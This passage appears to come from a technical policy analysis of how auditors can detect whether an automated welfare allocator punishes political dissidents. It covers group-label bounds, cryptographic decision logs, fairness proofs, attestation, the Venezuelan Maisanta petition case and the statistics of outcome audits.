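Surveys depend on candour, but Höglinger and Diekmann (2017) note in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research* that a considerable share of respondents in validation studies falsely deny sensitive behaviour. In an audit, the people the allocator has treated worst may have the strongest reason to keep quiet. Volunteers bias the result in the opposite direction, since many come forward because something has gone wrong. Auditors can use their accounts to choose which claims to test, but not to estimate how often dissidents are refused.

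Prediction uses a classifier to guess who is a dissident from names, addresses or online activity. It can cover the whole population without asking anyone, but it also labels some people as dissidents who are not, and this is the kind of mistake that can ruin the comparison. Missing most of the dissidents hardly biases it. In the running example of 10 million recipients and 50,000 dissidents, suppose the auditor's list contains only 1,000 dissidents, all correctly identified. The other 49,000 end up among the comparators, but with a true gap of half a percentage point they raise that group's refusal rate by less than 0.003 percentage points.

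### What a classifier does to the gap

Suppose a population of 10 million includes 50,000 dissidents, and a classifier correctly flags 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 40,000 dissidents and 99,500 other people, so only about 29% of the people it flags are dissidents.

If the allocator refuses 2.5% of dissidents' requests and 2% of everyone else's, the true gap is 0.5 percentage points. Most flagged people are not dissidents, and the allocator refuses them at the ordinary rate, so the flagged group's refusal rate is about 2.14%. The audit would report a gap of about 0.14 points, less than a third of the real one. More data would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 0.5. The auditor could correct it by dividing by 0.29 if the error rates were known and the errors were unrelated to provision.

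In practice, the classifier's errors are often related to other causes of refusal. For example, everyone it flags, dissident or not, might live in city districts where a staff shortage has raised the refusal rate to 2.14%. The audit would then report the same 0.14-point gap even though the allocator had treated every dissident no differently from their neighbours.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, found both effects in data on 1.85 million North Carolina voters, whose self-reported race is in the voter file. They matched each voter to the average car insurance premium for drivers of that age and sex in the same postcode, then compared premiums by reported race and by race guessed from names and addresses. Of the voters guessed to be Black, 74% had reported that they were Black. By reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66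 a month higher than White voters'. Misclassification alone would have reduced this gap to $1.71 by mixing the groups. By guessed race, the gap was $3.42, because the errors were related to local conditions that also went with higher premiums. Controlling for age, sex, income, poverty and unemployment did not remove the exaggeration.

Keeping the predicted probability instead of converting it to a yes or no preserves more information but does not remove the problem. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) tried this in an audit of high incomes that treated race as unobserved. The estimate was close to the true value for the best-measured of three group contrasts (0.034 against 0.028) but far off for the other two.

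A clean result based on a classifier's labels is no more reliable. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that decisions can be independent of a person's most likely group and still depend on their true group. Dissidents are an extreme case. Even in the running example's most rebellious district, only 10% of residents are dissidents, so a classifier that knows only the district will label everybody a non-dissident, and every allocator will pass a test based on those labels.

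### Bounds when group membership is unknown

*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) examines what an auditor can conclude without guessing. It assumes two datasets that nobody can link person by person. Both contain background variables such as postcodes, but one records decisions and the other records group membership. The auditor then knows each district's share of refusals and its share of dissidents, but not how many of the people refused are dissidents.

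If a share *d* of a district's residents are dissidents and the allocator refuses a share *r* of residents, the share who are both must satisfy

max(0, *d* + *r* − 1) ≤ share who are both ≤ min(*d*, *r*).

The overlap cannot be larger than either group, which sets the upper limit. The lower limit is above zero only when the two groups are too big to fit in the district without overlapping. Adding the limits over all districts and dividing by the total share of dissidents gives the range of possible refusal rates for dissidents. The same steps give the range for everyone else, and the two ranges together give the range for the gap between the two rates.

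The district with 100,000 residents and 10,000 dissidents shows how wide that range can be. At the normal rate, the allocator refuses 2,000 residents in a month. All of them could be dissidents, or none. The allocator could therefore be refusing anywhere from 0% to 20% of dissidents, and the gap could be anywhere from 2.2 percentage points in their favour to 20 against them. Kallus and colleagues prove that limits calculated this way are the tightest possible without further assumptions, however much data the auditor collects.

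A more accurate list of dissidents narrows the range, but nearly everyone on the list has to be a dissident. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 people on a list are dissidents, and the allocator refused 30 of the 1,000. The ten others can account for at most ten refusals, so the dissidents' refusal rate is between 2.0% and 3.0%. If only 950 were dissidents, the other 50 could account for all 30 refusals, and the dissidents' rate could be zero. In the paper's case studies, predicting race from location and income left wide ranges for racial gaps in mortgage lending, while genetic data, which predict race very well, left narrow ranges for gaps in drug doses.

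The range narrows to a single number if we assume that decisions do not depend on group membership among people with the same background variables. Kallus and colleagues consider this common assumption unrealistic for mortgages. It is even less suitable in an audit for political conditioning, because it presupposes that the allocator treats dissidents like other people with the same background variables.

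### Counting dissidents without naming them

The bounds are wide because nobody can link the two datasets. Cryptography could link them without showing anyone the names. *Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) splits each person's sensitive value between the organisation that runs a model and a regulator, so that neither can read it.

A small version of the protocol uses the numbers 0 to 99. A dissident's value is 1 and everyone else's is 0. The mother picks a random number, say 37, and sends it to the regulator. She sends the operator 1 − 37, which wraps round to 64. Each number alone looks random, but they add up to 101, and dropping the hundred leaves 1. To count the dissidents among the people the allocator refused, the regulator and the operator each add up the numbers they hold for those people, then combine only the totals. The real protocol uses 2⁶⁴ numbers and can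 keep the model secret from the regulator. On five datasets of up to 65,536 records, checking a trained model for fairness took less than a second on a laptop.

The amount of computation is therefore not much of an obstacle, but the regulator and the operator could reconstruct every value by pooling what they hold. Kilbertus and colleagues assume that the regulator has no incentive to do so, and note that more elaborate protocols would be needed where collusion is a concern. But a state allocator and a state regulator may answer to the same minister. Splitting each value among several holders, such as a court, a union and a foreign university, would be safer because all of them would have to cooperate to read it.

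Encryption also leaves two problems unsolved. If only dissidents submit values, the list of participants identifies them, so many ordinary recipients must take part and submit zeros. The protocol also cannot verify that the values are true. Supporters of the operator could claim to be dissidents, and their good treatment would shrink the measured gap between dissidents and other recipients, just as a classifier's false positives do.

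### Why randomised response is weak for rare groups

Randomised response protects people by adding noise to their answers. In the original design by Warner, as Karmakar and Ghosh (2025), in *Optimal Differentially Private Randomized Response Designs to Collect Sensitive Binary Data*, describe it, each respondent privately spins a spinner that lands on "dissident" with probability *p* and on "not a dissident" otherwise. The respondent reports only whether it landed on the correct description. A "yes" could come from anyone, but the overall share of yeses reveals the share of dissidents, π, because

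P(yes) = π*p* + (1 − π)(1 − *p*).

With 10,000 respondents and *p* = 0.75, a population with no dissidents would produce 2,500 yes answers on average, and one with 0.5% dissidents would produce 2,525. Chance typically moves the count by about 43 in either direction, enough to hide a difference of 25. Using the variance formula in Karmakar and Ghosh, the standard error of π, the estimated share of dissidents, is 0.87 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.5% share itself. Honest answers to a direct question would give a standard error of 0.07 points. Reducing the error to 0.1 points with the spinner would take about 755,000 respondents.

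Detecting unequal treatment is harder still. Somebody who answers yes has only a 1.5% chance of being a dissident, so a real gap of 0.5 points in refusals between dissidents and others would shrink to less than 0.01 points between people who answered yes and those who answered no. Setting *p* to 0.95 reduces the noise, but a yes then raises the chance that the respondent is a dissident from 0.5% to almost 9%, and a frightened person might reasonably decline to answer.

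People also make mistakes with the procedure. Höglinger and Diekmann tested a popular variant, in which respondents report only whether their answers to a sensitive and a harmless question match. They asked members of a German online panel about two things that almost none of them had experienced, receiving a donated organ and having Chagas disease, a tropical infection. Direct questions gave rates of about zero, but the variant gave 8% and 5%. An error of that size would far exceed the true share of a group that makes up 0.5% of the population.

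### When the audit's list becomes a blacklist

A list that identifies dissidents precisely enough for an audit can also be used to persecute them. Researchers used the Maisanta list to compare Venezuelan petitioners with other people, and any employer with a copy could use it to identify the petitioners. An auditor's list may also still exist after the auditor's intentions change, or after the government that promised to respect those intentions has been replaced.

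The danger depends on how the auditor got the names. The operator could find out for itself who spoke at public rallies, so a list of those speakers mostly saves it the work of compiling one. A membership list may expose people whom the allocator had never connected with the opposition. Prediction is the most dangerous method, as well as the worst in other respects. If the classifier's output leaked, 139,500 people would fall under suspicion, including 99,500 who had never opposed anyone.

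European law now permits some of this work under conditions. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. Under the regulation, providers and deployers of all AI systems now have a legal basis for using sensitive data, which in EU law includes political opinions, to detect and correct bias, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The use must be "strictly necessary". Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that sensitive data may be used only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate, that its re-use is limited, and that it must be deleted once the bias has been corrected.

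These limits are sensible, but providers and deployers supply and operate the allocator, so an audit of political conditioning has to keep the names from them. An outside auditor would probably need another legal basis, such as the explicit consent of the people on the list. Deletion is also hard to prove, and there is little reason to trust a promise to delete from an operator under suspicion.

The auditor can reduce the risk by starting with public acts, taking a sample instead of a full register, splitting the values among independent holders, and publishing totals only for large groups. A total for a village with one dissident would reveal how the allocator treated that person. None of this helps if the operator can seize whatever the auditor holds. In that case, the auditor should use only acts that are already public, even though the audit will then miss most of the quieter dissidents.

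## Keeping decision records that outsiders can check

An auditor who has a specific claim and a safe way to identify dissidents still needs reliable records of what the allocator did. Investigators could search FEMA's field notes only while FEMA kept the system running, so the agency under investigation controlled the evidence. A decision log is an append-only record of allocation decisions. The operator can add entries but cannot change or remove old ones without creating a mismatch that outsiders can detect.

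### What each entry has to contain

An auditor who looks at the household's case a year later has to reconstruct everything that happened, from the first enquiry about a Saturday carer to the end of any appeal.

| Field | What the operator records | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | What the family asked for, and any later messages | Family, auditor |
| Inputs | Every value the allocator used, including random numbers, and its source | Family, auditor |
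| Version | A code identifying the exact rules, model and prompt | Everyone |
| Decision | The outcome, the stated reason and any change by staff | Family, auditor |
| Times | When the request arrived and when the allocator decided | Family, auditor |
| Delivery | What arrived and when, with the family's confirmation or objection | Family, auditor, carer's employer |
| Appeal | The grounds, the result and the date of any correction | Family, auditor, appeal body |

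The auditor sees case numbers instead of names, and the public sees only versions and totals for large groups. The inputs are the most sensitive field because they show whether the allocator consulted, for example, a list of rally speakers. An auditor wants that evidence, but it is also a reason to keep the entry away from caseworkers.

Delivery and appeals come after the decision, so the operator adds them as new entries under the same case number. Requests that never reach a decision need entries too. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a log of AI agents' actions that omits any action an agent attempts outside its permissions. Zhang defends this as a trade-off, but a welfare log built the same way would omit a family whose form the website rejected as incomplete.

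The operator also has to keep the entries long enough. Zhang notes that the EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for the logs of high-risk systems. An amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Six months would be too short for this purpose, since some Tea Party groups waited more than three years for a decision from the IRS.

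### Hashes and Merkle trees

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, here 32 bytes long. The same file always gives the same hash, changing even a comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. So once an operator publishes a record's hash, it can't alter the record unnoticed.

A hash can still reveal a record whose contents are easy to guess. An employer who knew what the mother had requested could hash one version ending in "approved" and another ending in "refused", then see which matched. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it and giving that number only to the family and the auditor.

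A Merkle tree combines many hashes into one. With eight entries, the operator builds it in three steps:

1. It hashes each entry. These eight hashes are the leaves.
2. It joins the leaves in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four hashes.
3. It repeats this until one hash is left. That hash is the root, which the operator signs and publishes.

A change to any entry changes its leaf, the hash above the leaf, and so on up to the root.

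Suppose the family's refusal is the third entry. The family can compute the third leaf from its own copy of the record. To prove that the entry is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: the fourth leaf, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The family hashes its leaf with the first of these, hashes the result with the second, and hashes that result with the third. If the final hash equals the published root, the entry is in the log. This is called an inclusion proof, and it reveals nothing readable about anyone else.

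A proof for a log of eight entries needs three hashes, and each time the log doubles in size, the proof needs one more. Ten million lies between 2²³ and 2²⁴, so a log of that size needs about 24 hashes per proof, or 768 bytes. Zhang's measurements fit this pattern, with 14 hashes and 448 bytes for 10,000 entries. In the running example, a full year of decisions is 120 million entries, which would need 27 hashes per proof.

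A consistency proof shows that nobody has changed the log's earlier entries. Suppose the log had four entries in March and has eight in April, and the auditor kept the March root. The operator supplies the combined hash of entries 5 to 8, and the auditor hashes the March root together with it. The result equals the April root only if the first four entries are still there, unaltered and in the same order. For ten million entries, the proof needs at most 25 hashes.

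These proofs don't preserve the records. If an operator deletes the entries and keeps only the hashes, the evidence is lost even if everyone can see that the operator deleted it. So a court or archive outside the operator's control should hold an encrypted copy.

### The model of Certificate Transparency

Websites already use logs of this kind. Companies called certification authorities issue the certificates that assure a browser it has reached the real site of, say, a bank. If an authority issues a fraudster a certificate for the bank's address, the bank may never find out. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit certificates to public Merkle logs, and the bank can search the logs for certificates it did not order. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) says that the logs let the people affected detect wrongful certificates but do not prevent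 them. The IETF's *Key Transparency Protocol* (2025) also builds on Merkle trees.

Certificate logs are only a partial model for provision, because anyone can read them, and an allocator's log contains private information such as diagnoses and debts. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCT*, raise the same objection for records of conversations with AI systems. If outsiders see only hashes, each family can check its own entry, but only an auditor with access to many entries can compare one family with another.

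Logging is also harder to enforce for refusals than for certificates. Laurie and colleagues intend browsers to eventually reject certificates that are missing from the logs, which would make unlogged certificates useless. But a refusal to send a carer takes effect whether or not the operator logs it. To create a similar incentive, the law could treat a request as approved if the log contains no decision after, say, 30 days.

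### Receipts

A log can be intact and still lack a family's request because the operator never entered it. Giving the family a signed receipt lets it prove the omission. For example, a certificate log returns a signed timestamp when it accepts a certificate, and its operator must then add the entry within a fixed time. If the operator cannot produce an inclusion proof after that, the signed timestamp is evidence of the failure that anyone can verify.

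The family should get one receipt when it makes the request and another with the decision. If the operator issued receipts only for decisions, a family whose request was ignored would have no proof that it had made one.

Omissions can be discovered even if most people never check their receipts. If the operator leaves out its refusals of 500 dissidents, and each independently has a 1% chance of checking, the probability that at least one discovers the omission is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The operator could reduce the risk of discovery by leaving out people who are unlikely to check, such as people with dementia. Having software check every receipt automatically, or a union check its members' receipts, would be safer.

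Speed is not a serious obstacle. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured a receipt system on a single computer. It issued about 242 receipts a second when it waited for the record to reach permanent storage, and about 27,000 when it didn't wait. Each receipt states whether the system waited, because a crash could erase a record held only in memory. The running example's ten million decisions a month average about four a second, and even the slower method could issue receipts for all of them in under twelve hours. Beshane tested the system with a simple text-matching rule, so the figures don't include the time a language model would take to decide.

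### Showing different logs to different people

An operator could keep two logs, one for the mother that includes her refusal and one for the auditor that leaves it out. Each would have its own root, and every proof would be correct for the log it came from. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can get around their checks this way, and they leave the remedy to other work. An earlier draft, *TRANS (Public Notary Transparency)*, made the stronger claim that comparing roots would detect the deception efficiently. Comparing roots does work, but only if someone checks the mother's root against the auditor's.

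The operator signs each root with the time and the number of entries. If the mother and the auditor hold different roots signed for the same number of entries, the signatures prove that the operator showed them different logs. If the numbers differ, they can ask the operator for a consistency proof, which it can produce only if the longer log is a continuation of the shorter one. In Xing and colleagues' system, a user's devices exchange signed roots over encrypted channels to catch a server that shows them different histories.

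An allocator's operator could print the latest root, usually written as 64 characters, on every payment statement. Independent monitors such as a newspaper, a union and a foreign university could each publish it too. Recipients could then check that the root on their statement matches the one the monitors published, provided they can reach the monitors through a channel the operator does not control.

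Comparing roots can also expose the people who do it. If the operator produced a new root for every enquiry, it could recognise a dissident's root when an auditor later quoted it. Laurie and colleagues mention this risk and limit how often a log may produce new roots.

### Committing to the rules in advance

A cryptographic commitment stops the operator from writing the rules after it has seen who applied, which a log of decisions does not. Before the month begins, the operator hashes the rules, the model and the prompt together with a long random number, and publishes the hash. Outsiders learn nothing about the files from the hash. When the auditor later receives the files and the random number, she hashes them again and compares the result with the published hash to detect any substitution.

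*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) calls the aim procedural regularity, which means that an authority announces rules and applies them consistently in each case. It points out that publishing a rule does not show that officials applied it to a particular person. The operator therefore has to connect the commitment to every entry. Beshane's prototype does this by computing the version code from the same file that the program runs, so nobody can label a decision with a different policy. The safeguard fails if the operator replaces the program.

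The version codes are also useful evidence. Suppose one version of the model made almost all of April's ten million decisions, and a second version made 10,000, of which 4,000 concerned dissidents. If the operator had assigned people to the second version at random, about 50 of its decisions would have concerned dissidents.

But a commitment doesn't make the rules fair. An operator can commit to a model that learned a bias in training and then apply that model consistently. Kroll and colleagues accept that procedural regularity does not guarantee good policy. They add that people who examine only their own decisions cannot discover discrimination.

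### Verifiable lotteries for scarce provision

Where needs are equal and provision is scarce, a lottery gives the auditor a known standard, as a flat entitlement does. If 1,000 households with equal needs apply for 300 Saturday carers, each has a 30% chance, and the 40 dissident households among them should win about 12 places. However, an operator can hide favouritism in a draw that nobody can repeat. As Kroll explained in an article for LSE, a reviewer who cannot reproduce the computer's random state cannot confirm that the right person won, even with the full code.

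Cryptographers' commitments solve most of this problem. Take 100 households competing for one carer:

1. The operator numbers the households from 0 to 99, publishes the Merkle root of the list and gives each household a receipt with its number.
2. The operator, a court and a union each choose a secret number from 0 to 99 and publish a commitment to it.
3. They reveal the numbers, say 12, 85 and 40. The sum is 137, and dropping the hundred leaves 37, so household 37 wins.

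Anyone can repeat the addition. Every household has the same chance if even one of the three contributors picks a number at random and keeps it secret until all the commitments are public.

The contributor who reveals their number last learns the result before everyone else. If that is the operator, and it can force a new draw by claiming to have lost its number, it can block a particular dissident by making that claim whenever she would have won. With one redraw allowed, her chance falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and the operator would not have to interfere in 99 draws out of 100. The operator should therefore reveal its number first. Even then, a fair draw protects only the households that enter it, and the operator can still declare a dissident ineligible beforehand.

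### Zero-knowledge proofs of fairness

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. An operator could use one to show that a committed model meets a definition of fairness while keeping the model secret. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) and *FAIRZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) present systems that prove different things.

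| System | What it proves | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| FairProof, Yadav and colleagues | Individual fairness: changing this person's sensitive attributes, such as race, would not change the decision, and neither would small changes in the other inputs | 1.17 minutes per person on a credit dataset, for a very small network |
| OATH, Franzese and colleagues | Group fairness: favourable decisions were about equally common in both groups, among people the model actually served | 9.7 seconds per decision in the audit, for 42.5 million parameters |
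| FairZK, Zhang and colleagues | Group fairness: the gap in favourable decisions cannot exceed a limit calculated from the model and population averages | 343 seconds for a whole model with 47 million parameters |

FairProof comes closest to the definition of political conditioning because it concerns what would happen to one person if only her politics changed. But the certificate covers only attributes that the model receives as separate inputs. If the allocator relies on a proxy such as the postcode, changing a person's recorded politics does not affect the decision, and she can still get a certificate. The computing load might be manageable for a small model, since certificates for ten million decisions a month, at 1.17 minutes each, would keep about 270 processors busy.

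OATH deals with a different trick, in which the provider shows auditors a fair model but uses another to serve the public. Clients commit to their queries when they make them, so the provider cannot later invent easier cases. The auditor then checks only a sample, which, according to Zhang and colleagues, reduces the number of proofs from a million to about 7,600. OATH can prove several group measures, including demographic parity, which compares groups' rates of favourable decisions without accounting for need. If dissidents needed more care than others and an honest allocator would refuse 1% of their requests, an allocator that refused 2% of everyone's requests would pass a demographic parity test while penalising dissidents.

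The size of the permitted gap matters too. In the running example, refusal rates are 3% for dissidents and 2% for others, so a proof that the gap is below two percentage points would certify the conditioning as fair. OATH also assumes that each query includes the person's group. In a political audit, the operator would therefore have to hold a political label for everybody, which is a list the audit should keep away from it.

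FairZK avoids individual records by using population averages, such as the difference in mean income between two groups. A census can supply these averages for women and men but not for dissidents, because no census counts them. The limit FairZK proves also doesn't show which model made a particular decision, so recipients need a separate proof of that.

None of the three tested a large language model. Zhang and colleagues cite another system that needed 15 minutes on graphics processors to prove one answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proofs for one month's ten million decisions would take about 285 years on the same equipment. Faster methods may well have appeared since, but they would have to be thousands of times faster to keep up.

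### Attested evaluation on protected hardware

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes remote attestation, which uses special hardware instead of a mathematical proof. Some processors have a protected area whose memory even the computer's owner cannot normally read. When the system starts, the processor hashes the program, model, scoring rules and prompt loaded there, and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's maker. An outside verifier then compares the signed hash with a public manifest that the funding agency signed when it adopted the policy.

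For each application, the protected area then produces a signed bundle. It contains the model's answer, the measurement, a timestamp from an independent authority, and hashes of the original application, the cleaned-up text, everything the model received and the answer. An auditor can check that the approved model ran and that nobody altered the answer afterwards. An applicant who kept the original file can check that the agency hashed the same file.

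These checks work only if the chip maker protects its keys, the chip's built-in software keeps the area isolated, and the verification service compares measurements honestly. Bicakci warns that an adversary with a state's resources might forge an attestation. This is a serious weakness for an allocator, because its operator may be a state. Using chips from makers in different countries would help, since an attacker would have to defeat all of them. Someone independent of the agency also needs to keep the manifest, or the agency could approve any model it wanted.

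Bicakci says that attestation does not prove fairness. In his design, a human panel makes the final decision and the agency records it separately. If an allocator worked this way, an official could refuse to send the carer even though the attested recommendation was to send one. The auditor would need both records to see where the outcome had changed.

Bicakci wants to hide the scoring rules so that applicants cannot write proposals to please the model. But the criteria for a welfare entitlement are already public, so a welfare operator has less reason to keep independent auditors from examining the model directly.

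### What an intact log can hide

Hashes can show that a log entry was changed after it was recorded, but not that its inputs were false to begin with. If a doctor describes a grandmother's need as "severe" and the allocator records it as "moderate", every hash will still match. Beshane's prototype does not authenticate the inputs it receives, and Zhang's system likewise records what an agent reports having done. The doctor could sign the assessment, and the operator could include that signature in the log entry and list the inputs on the family's receipt, so that the family could spot the error.

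The family cannot check a claim of "lack of capacity", but an auditor with access to many entries can. If the log shows that the allocator gave a Saturday carer to a nearby household that had the same needs and asked later, "lack of capacity" was at best an incomplete reason. Delivery entries also need an outside check, because an operator can log a visit that never took place. The family's signature is useful evidence of a visit only if the family can safely refuse to sign.

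Offers that the allocator never makes are harder to detect. It might invite some families to join a trial of weekend care but not tell a dissident mother about it. Because she made no request, she has no receipt and no missing entry to report, and the log is still complete by its own rules. For an auditor to detect this, the operator would have to log everyone who was eligible for each discretionary offer, as well as who received it. The auditor could then compare how often eligible dissidents and other eligible people received offers.

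The reason for a decision is the hardest omission to repair. With the exact model, inputs and random numbers, an auditor can rerun a decision and confirm that it came from the committed model, but this does not explain why the model refused. *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (Kim, 2017), a reply to Kroll and colleagues, argues that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code. If the model refused the family because many dissidents live in the family's district, the entry may list the postcode among forty other inputs without showing that it was the one that mattered.

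## Testing outcomes for a gap between dissidents and others

An auditor cannot tell, even from a complete log, why the allocator refused one family a Saturday carer. But with thousands of entries, the auditor can run an outcome audit, which tests whether the allocator refuses dissidents like the mother more often than similar people who have never opposed anyone.

### Writing the plan before opening the records

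The auditor first writes a plan for the whole test. For care requests, she might define dissidents as people named in newspapers as speakers at lawful rallies this spring, and choose 0.5 percentage points as the smallest gap in refusal rates worth acting on. The plan should also describe the comparison group and the result she would accept as evidence of equal treatment. She can publish a hash of the plan, as the operator does with its rules.

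She then matches each dissident with several other people who applied in the same month and have the same household size and assessed need. She matches only on published criteria, as they stood before the act of dissent. If exact matches run out, she can use a regression, but she then has to assume how need affects refusals.

Suppose the allocator refused 175 of 7,000 dissidents (2.5%) and 2.0% of a very large matched group. The gap is 0.5 points, with a standard error of 0.19. The 95% confidence interval, a range built to contain the true gap in 95 of 100 such audits, is 0.13 to 0.87 points. If the allocator had refused only 140 of the dissidents, the estimated gap would have been zero, but the interval would still have reached 0.33 points. Across 50,000 dissidents, that could mean about 160 extra refusals a month, a possibility an auditor would leave out by reporting only "no significant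 difference."

The auditor also has to decide whether to compare applicants or everyone eligible. Suppose 80% of the government's supporters apply for a benefit and only 50% of dissidents do, and the allocator approves 90% of each. Then 72% of supporters and 45% of dissidents receive it, although the allocator treated every application alike. *How Clientelism Works* (Rodríguez, 2024) shows with a formal model that loyalists can be over-represented among recipients even if a government makes everyone the same offer, because they give up less by accepting it. The auditor needs both comparisons, since comparing only applicants removes the gap caused by different application rates but misses dissidents who stopped applying because they expected a refusal.

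### Venezuela's petition signers

Between November 2002 and December 2003, opponents of Venezuelan president Hugo Chávez organised three petitions for a vote on removing him. About 4.7 million people signed at least one. A pro-government legislator put the signers' names online, and a billboard in Caracas read, "Your Vote is Secret, Your Signature is Not." Chávez won the recall vote in August 2004.

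By then, the names from the third petition were in a computer program called Maisanta, which covered 12.4 million registered voters. Anyone who typed in a voter's identity card number could see that voter's name and address, whether they had signed, and whether they took part in several government social programmes. After the vote, the program spread through public offices.

Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2011), in *The Price of Political Opposition*, used the same list to measure what happened to the signers. Their 2009 working paper describes the method at length. Venezuela's national household survey recorded earnings and jobs but not political views, so they linked it to the list by birth date, sex and parish, a unit of about 25,000 people. Maisanta did not record sex, so they inferred it from first names. If several voters shared all the identifying details, they kept them only if all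 had signed the same way. The final sample had 145,937 people. Matches were easier in small parishes, so they gave people from large ones more weight.

Before the petitions, signers earned about 9.5% more than non-signers. In data from 1997 to 2006, this gap was roughly stable until 2004 and then fell by 5%. Signers' employment rate also fell relative to non-signers', by 1.3 percentage points in the published version and 1.5 in the working paper. An auditor with data only from 2005 and 2006 would probably have found that signers still earned more than non-signers, and might have concluded that nobody had punished them.

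In the working paper, the 95% interval for the fall in earnings is about 2% to 8% with all the controls included. The interval for employment almost reaches zero, so that result is less certain.

The best evidence that the list itself mattered comes from people who had signed only the first or second petition against Chávez. Maisanta did not mark them as signers. *The Cost of Sunshine* (Marron 2011), an economist's summary of the published paper, reports that their earnings and employment did not decline. General hostility to the opposition would presumably have affected them too.

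### Other explanations for the signers' losses

People choose whether to sign a petition. In the working paper's model, a person signs if their dislike of Chávez outweighs the punishment they expect. If the people who disliked him most would have lost income under his government anyway, part of the measured loss was not punishment.

To check this, the researchers looked at non-signers who resembled the signers because they had more schooling or worked in occupations and sectors with many signers. These people had not lost ground significantly in 2005 and 2006 compared with the years before 2003. But compared with 2003 and 2004, non-signers in sectors with many signers did lose ground, by about 5.5% after adjusting for personal characteristics. This could explain only part of the signers' loss. For example, if signers were 20 percentage points more likely than others to work in those sectors,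 the 5.5% loss there would lower signers' average earnings by about 1%.

The losses also began earlier than the yearly averages suggest. People who signed the third petition had lost about 9% by 2005 and 2006, but they had already lost about 3% by 2003 and 2004, mostly before Maisanta spread. Employers may have used the earlier lists posted online, or these signers may have been doing worse for some other reason. Signers had also become 2.8 percentage points more likely to work informally, which usually means worse pay and less security, and 2.1 points of that increase had come by 2003 and 2004.

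Some signers may have left government jobs by choice. In 2008, the researchers commissioned a survey of 1,248 people, 13% of whom had changed jobs since 2002. About a tenth of those who had changed jobs, or some 17 people, gave political reasons, and they included both people who had resigned and people who had been dismissed. Documents add a little information that the statistics lack. For example, Human Rights Watch reported that a minister told staff of the state oil company that anyone who disagreed with the government should give up their post.

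The survey data have another weakness. The public files left out birth dates from the second half of 2004 onwards, so the researchers could include later respondents only if an earlier round had identified them. The make-up of the sample therefore changed at about the time the earnings gap did. This would distort the result only if the signers who stayed in the survey differed from the non-signers who stayed, which is possible because 90% of people dropped out before completing all six rounds.

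Retaliation through the list is still the most plausible explanation, because the losses grew when the program spread and fell only on people it marked. The size of the penalty is less certain. The study covers wages and jobs under human officials and employers, so it provides little evidence about how an automated welfare system would behave.

### Timing a penalty when people protest on different dates

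Most Venezuelan signers were exposed at about the same time, but an allocator's dissidents might speak out in any month. The auditor therefore uses an event-time comparison, in which month 0 for each dissident is the month the allocator could first have seen the dissent. For each month from a year before to a year after, she calculates the gap between dissidents and matched people who had not dissented by then. If the gap is near zero until month 0 and then rises, a penalty is likely. If it opens three months earlier, poor service may have prompted the protest.

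The Venezuelan case suggests separating the date of the act from the date it became visible. If a newspaper reports in June that the mother spoke at the March rally, a penalty based on that report should begin in June.

The auditor can then run placebo checks, which look for an effect where there should be none. She can pretend that every protest happened a year earlier, or compare flat payments that the allocator had no discretion over. A gap in either check is a reason to distrust the comparison group. She can also shuffle the label "dissident" within each matched group a thousand times, recalculating the gap each time. If the real gap is larger than 990 of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

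A before-and-after comparison also needs people whom the event did not affect. In January 2022, the Venezuelan state of Barinas unexpectedly had to repeat its election for governor. Rodríguez compared the change in government food packages there with the change in neighbouring Apure, which had no repeat. The election made Barinas voters more likely to receive packages, and the increase was larger for moderate opposition and third-party voters. An auditor who puts every critic in one group might therefore miss conditioning, because favours for persuadable critics could cancel out a penalty for committed opponents.

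### How many dissidents an audit needs

In the running example, the allocator normally refuses 2% of requests. With a very large comparison group, the number of dissidents needed to detect a higher rate is approximately

*n* = [1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Here *p*₀ is the normal refusal rate and *p*₁ is the true rate for dissidents. The 1.96 keeps the false-positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives a power of 80%.

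| True refusal rate for dissidents | Dissidents needed |
|---|---|
| 3.0% | 1,750 |
| 2.5% | 6,600 |
| 2.2% | 39,600 |

To detect a rise to 2.5%, the auditor should plan for roughly 7,000 dissidents, since some records will be unusable. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed. Detecting a rise to 2.2% would require most of the country's 50,000 dissidents.

The number of dissidents needed also depends on the size of the comparison group. If the two groups are the same size, detecting a 2.5% gap takes about 13,800 people in each. Using four comparators per dissident removes most of the disadvantage of a small comparison group, because the auditor then needs only about a quarter more dissidents than with an unlimited number of comparators.

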